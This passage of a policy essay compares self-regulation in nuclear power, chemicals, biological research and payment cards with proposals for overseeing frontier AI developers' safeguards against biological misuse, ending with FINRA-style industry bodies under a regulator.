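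Responsible Care may have protected the chemical industry's reputation better than it protected the environment. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major crisis, and that this harm fell once the industry had set up the programme. This benefits members, but if public anger fades while pollution continues, they also lose a reason to improve.

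The chemical industry's record is an imperfect guide to AI for two reasons. A dozen AI developers can watch one another much more easily than 1,500 chemical companies could. But an AI developer has to prevent deliberate harm by customers, whereas a chemical company controls its own emissions.

### Biological research

In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated danger. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda.

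The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into the NIH Guidelines in 1976. An institution that accepts NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the Guidelines to all its research of this kind, including projects funded by others. It must also have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. NIH can withdraw funding for violations, which is a serious threat to a university. But a private company without NIH money does not have to follow the Guidelines, and federal policy on buying synthetic DNA now has the same gap. Cambridge, Massachusetts, closed the gap in the Guidelines locally in 1977 by requiring every laboratory in the city to follow them.

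NIH relaxed the Guidelines over the following years because the feared accidents did not happen. This is a good precedent for starting with strict safeguards and loosening them as evidence accumulates. However, biologists could learn from a very large number of contained experiments. The evidence about deliberate attacks will not be as clear, because attacks are so rare that a few years without one would not prove anything.

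Congress turned to binding law when it became concerned about deliberate misuse. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician with links to white supremacists, obtained plague bacteria by mail. A law passed the next year led to controls on transfers of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to everyone who possesses or uses these agents. Laboratories now have to register, the FBI checks the people with access, and federal inspectors visit the laboratories. Violations can lead to fines of hundreds of thousands of dollars and, in some cases, prison. Texas A&M University paid $1 million in 2008 after failing to report that staff had been exposed to select agents, and it had to suspend its research on them for a time.

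These rules made research more expensive. Dias and colleagues estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2010 that the cost of each paper on anthrax or Ebola rose two- to fivefold after the new laws, although the field grew. No one knows how many attacks the rules have prevented. The rules also offer limited protection against approved insiders. The FBI concluded that the 2001 letters came from a scientist at an army laboratory whose job included working with anthrax.

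Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels, which run from BSL-1 for harmless microbes to BSL-4 for viruses such as Ebola. It kept the principle that protections should increase with danger but left out much of what makes the laboratory levels a common standard. Federal health agencies publish the laboratory levels, so BSL-3 means much the same across the United States, while ASL-3 is defined by Anthropic's own current policy. Official guidance also recommends levels for well-known pathogens, so a laboratory seldom has to decide alone how dangerous its material is. Under the NIH Guidelines, the committee that reviews the work includes outsiders.

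The two sets of levels also have different purposes. A BSL-4 laboratory is designed to keep a virus in, while an AI developer sells access to its model and has to stop a few customers from misusing it. The select agent rules, with their identity checks and federal inspections, are a closer precedent. But they depend on a list of known dangerous agents and a limited number of places that hold them. Developers don't have an agreed list of dangerous abilities, and officials could not register every copy of an open-weight model.

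### Payment cards

The payment-card standard shows that a private rule can have force. Around 2000, each card network wrote its own security requirements, so a shop that accepted several cards had to follow several sets of rules. In 2004 the networks agreed on a single Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and in 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded a council to maintain it.

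The card networks enforce the standard through contracts with the banks that process card payments, and those banks impose it on merchants through their own contracts. The largest merchants need a formal assessment every year, while small ones usually complete a self-assessment questionnaire. A merchant that breaks the rules may have to pay monthly charges or cover the cost of fraud. The most severe penalty, which few merchants could survive, is losing the ability to take cards.

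Even with these penalties, companies that had passed their assessments suffered large thefts. In 2009 Visa removed the payment processor Heartland from its list of compliant companies after criminals stole data on more than 100 million cards. The retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, about two months before thieves began taking some 40 million card numbers. Visa said in 2009 that no company had yet been found fully compliant at the time of a breach. This is weak evidence that the standard works, because investigators who examine a large company after a theft will nearly always find some lapse. Verizon, which sells compliance assessments, reported that fewer than three in ten of the organisations it examined in 2019 had stayed fully compliant between annual assessments. An annual test of AI safeguards would have the same problem, since some models' refusal rates changed by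 more than ten percentage points within weeks.

The card networks can also make a careless shop repay much of the cost of a breach, but an AI developer could not repay the damage from a pandemic, whatever its contracts required.

### What the four standards have in common

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Biological research | Payment cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the standard | Three Mile Island | Bhopal and falling public trust | Scientists' concern about recombinant DNA; later, fear of attacks | Fraud and conflicting rules |
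| Who wrote it | INPO | Trade association | NIH, building on scientists' proposals; later, Congress and federal agencies | Card networks |
| Who inspects | INPO staff and peers; separately, the NRC | At first, members themselves; later, outside auditors | Local committees; for select agents, federal inspectors | Assessors for large merchants; small ones assess themselves |
| What failure costs | Low ranking, dearer insurance, possible closure by the NRC | Pressure from other members; expulsion in theory | Loss of funding; for select agents, fines or prison | Charges, fraud costs, loss of card payments |
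| What the evidence shows | Favourable case studies, but no comparison group | No cut in pollution, probably fewer accidents | Higher research costs; effect on attacks unknown | Many companies lapse between assessments |

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but can find out what each company is doing. Responsible Care had neither such penalties nor such outsiders in the 1990s. INPO could rely on the NRC for both, and the card networks have contracts and assessors. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) names three problems that such outsiders would have to control: bad performers may join to hide their poor performance, members may not make the effort they promised, and non-members may benefit from the industry's improved reputation without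 contributing to it.

Other conditions also helped some of these standards succeed, and frontier AI meets them unevenly:

| Condition | Where it was present | Frontier AI and biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies | Nuclear power | Yes at the frontier, but open-weight developers soon follow |
| Shared reputation | Nuclear power and chemicals | Partly, though companies also compete on safety |
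| Visible failures | Payment cards, reactor and chemical accidents | Rarely |
| Agreed measures | Nuclear power, payment cards, toxic emissions | Only drafts |
| Credible regulator | Nuclear power, select agents | In Europe on paper; in the United States, hardly |
| Someone able to exclude violators | Payment cards, select agents, federally funded research | Nobody with a clear power to do so |

Companies can monitor each other more easily when there are few of them, but standards can be enforced in a large industry too. The card networks police millions of shops because they can cut any of them off. A small group can also fail to recruit newcomers. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several start-ups are reluctant to join, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). AI developers would face this problem sooner. Every major American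 laboratory except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, according to Lawfare, but open-weight models reach the general ability of older frontier models within months. An association of today's leaders would therefore soon leave out some developers with models capable enough to matter.

The nuclear and chemical industries both acted because their companies shared a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI developers are in a similar position, because one catastrophe would damage public trust in all of them. But AI developers are also rivals in a way that utilities with their own territories were not. Anthropic hopes to recruit better staff by being more responsible than its competitors, so it benefits when people notice the difference. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* favours self-regulation but says the need to collaborate is the biggest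 hurdle to it. King and Lenox write that a common standard can act as a "smoke screen", because careless members look the same as careful ones. If outsiders can't tell the difference, a company that cares only about its reputation can save money by looking safe without being safe.

The biggest disadvantage of safeguards against biological misuse, compared with those in the other industries, is that their failures are hard to see. Card fraud appears on a customer's statement within weeks, and banks can often trace a batch of stolen cards to one shop. A chatbot's safeguards may fail many times without anyone noticing, since most people who receive a dangerous answer will never use it. If somebody did carry out an attack, investigators might be unable to tell which model had helped, or whether any had. Because developers can't wait for real failures to learn from, they need to provoke failures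 in tests, such as attempts by outsiders to jailbreak a model, and share the results.

The need for agreed measures is clearest in the chemical industry. Researchers found that Responsible Care had not reduced pollution, but they could do so only because federal law made factories report their emissions, whether or not their owners were members. King and Lenox think a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries. SecureBio's BioTIER is an early equivalent of the emissions data for AI, because an evaluator can run it on any public model without the developer's help. Like the emissions data, it measures behavior rather than whether a company has a policy. But it covers only refusals, so outsiders still depend on what companies let them see of their monitoring and the security of their model weights.

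INPO's members knew that the NRC would act if they did not. The Los Angeles Times article suggests that AI's biggest problem may be that the American government has lost any such ability to intervene credibly. The Commerce Department did force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, but a sudden order followed by informal negotiation gives companies little idea of how to avoid another. The European Commission's powers over AI models are more like the NRC's, though they are new. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals to borrow from the nuclear industry's safety regulation, liability law and incident reporting. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks were below limits set in advance.

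No organisation can exclude an AI developer the way a card network can exclude a shop. The large cloud companies come closest, since they host models from many developers and could write safeguards into their contracts. This might work well for small developers and for businesses that host open-weight models. But Google and Microsoft also make their own models, so they would be judging competitors, and anyone with enough hardware could avoid using a cloud company. Insurers might put some pressure on developers, as they do on nuclear operators, but they would struggle to price the risk of a biological attack because nobody can estimate it. An industry association could try to punish its own members, but King and Lenox note that competition law often limits such punishment.

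### An industry body under a regulator

In 2026 several proposals tried to supply the missing conditions by combining industry expertise with public authority. In July Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Within days the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would fund the body, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-model developers. The most advanced developers would have to submit new models for a safety review before selling them (Le360, *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA*, 2026).

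FINRA writes its own rules, but the SEC has to approve them, and brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. The Frontier Model Forum, as Lawfare points out, has no statutory authority, mandatory membership or government oversight. A law could provide all three. According to Le360, such a law would also protect the companies from accusations of forming a cartel, but President Trump and several of his allies in Congress have repeatedly said they do not want to constrain the industry.

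Some critics object to giving the industry such a large role, even under supervision. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI developer Cohere, does not think a small group of companies should write the rules for everyone. He has an interest in the matter, because Cohere would have to follow rules that larger rivals had helped to write, but his concern is reasonable. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, concludes from financial regulation that industry bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

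Researchers who have studied this for AI mostly take a similar view. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for frontier models, but that it could help build the infrastructure for formal rules. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an industry whose members are the only standard-setters cannot supply the independent authority that certification needs, though it leaves open whether a consortium with accredited laboratories and independent auditors could do better. Simpson, Ortega and Trager's *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, and argues from aviation and nuclear power that industry initiatives can make good use of companies' expertise. The nuclear record supports this claim, but INPO had the NRC's backing. When a White House commission considered a similar body for oil drilling after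 the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation.

AI developers could copy one of INPO's methods without waiting for a law. An independent evaluator could test every company's biological safeguards in the same way and show the chief executives a private ranking once a year. The chemical association also relied on executives to embarrass one another at private meetings, but this had no measurable effect on pollution. The ranking would probably achieve more if a regulator could see it too.
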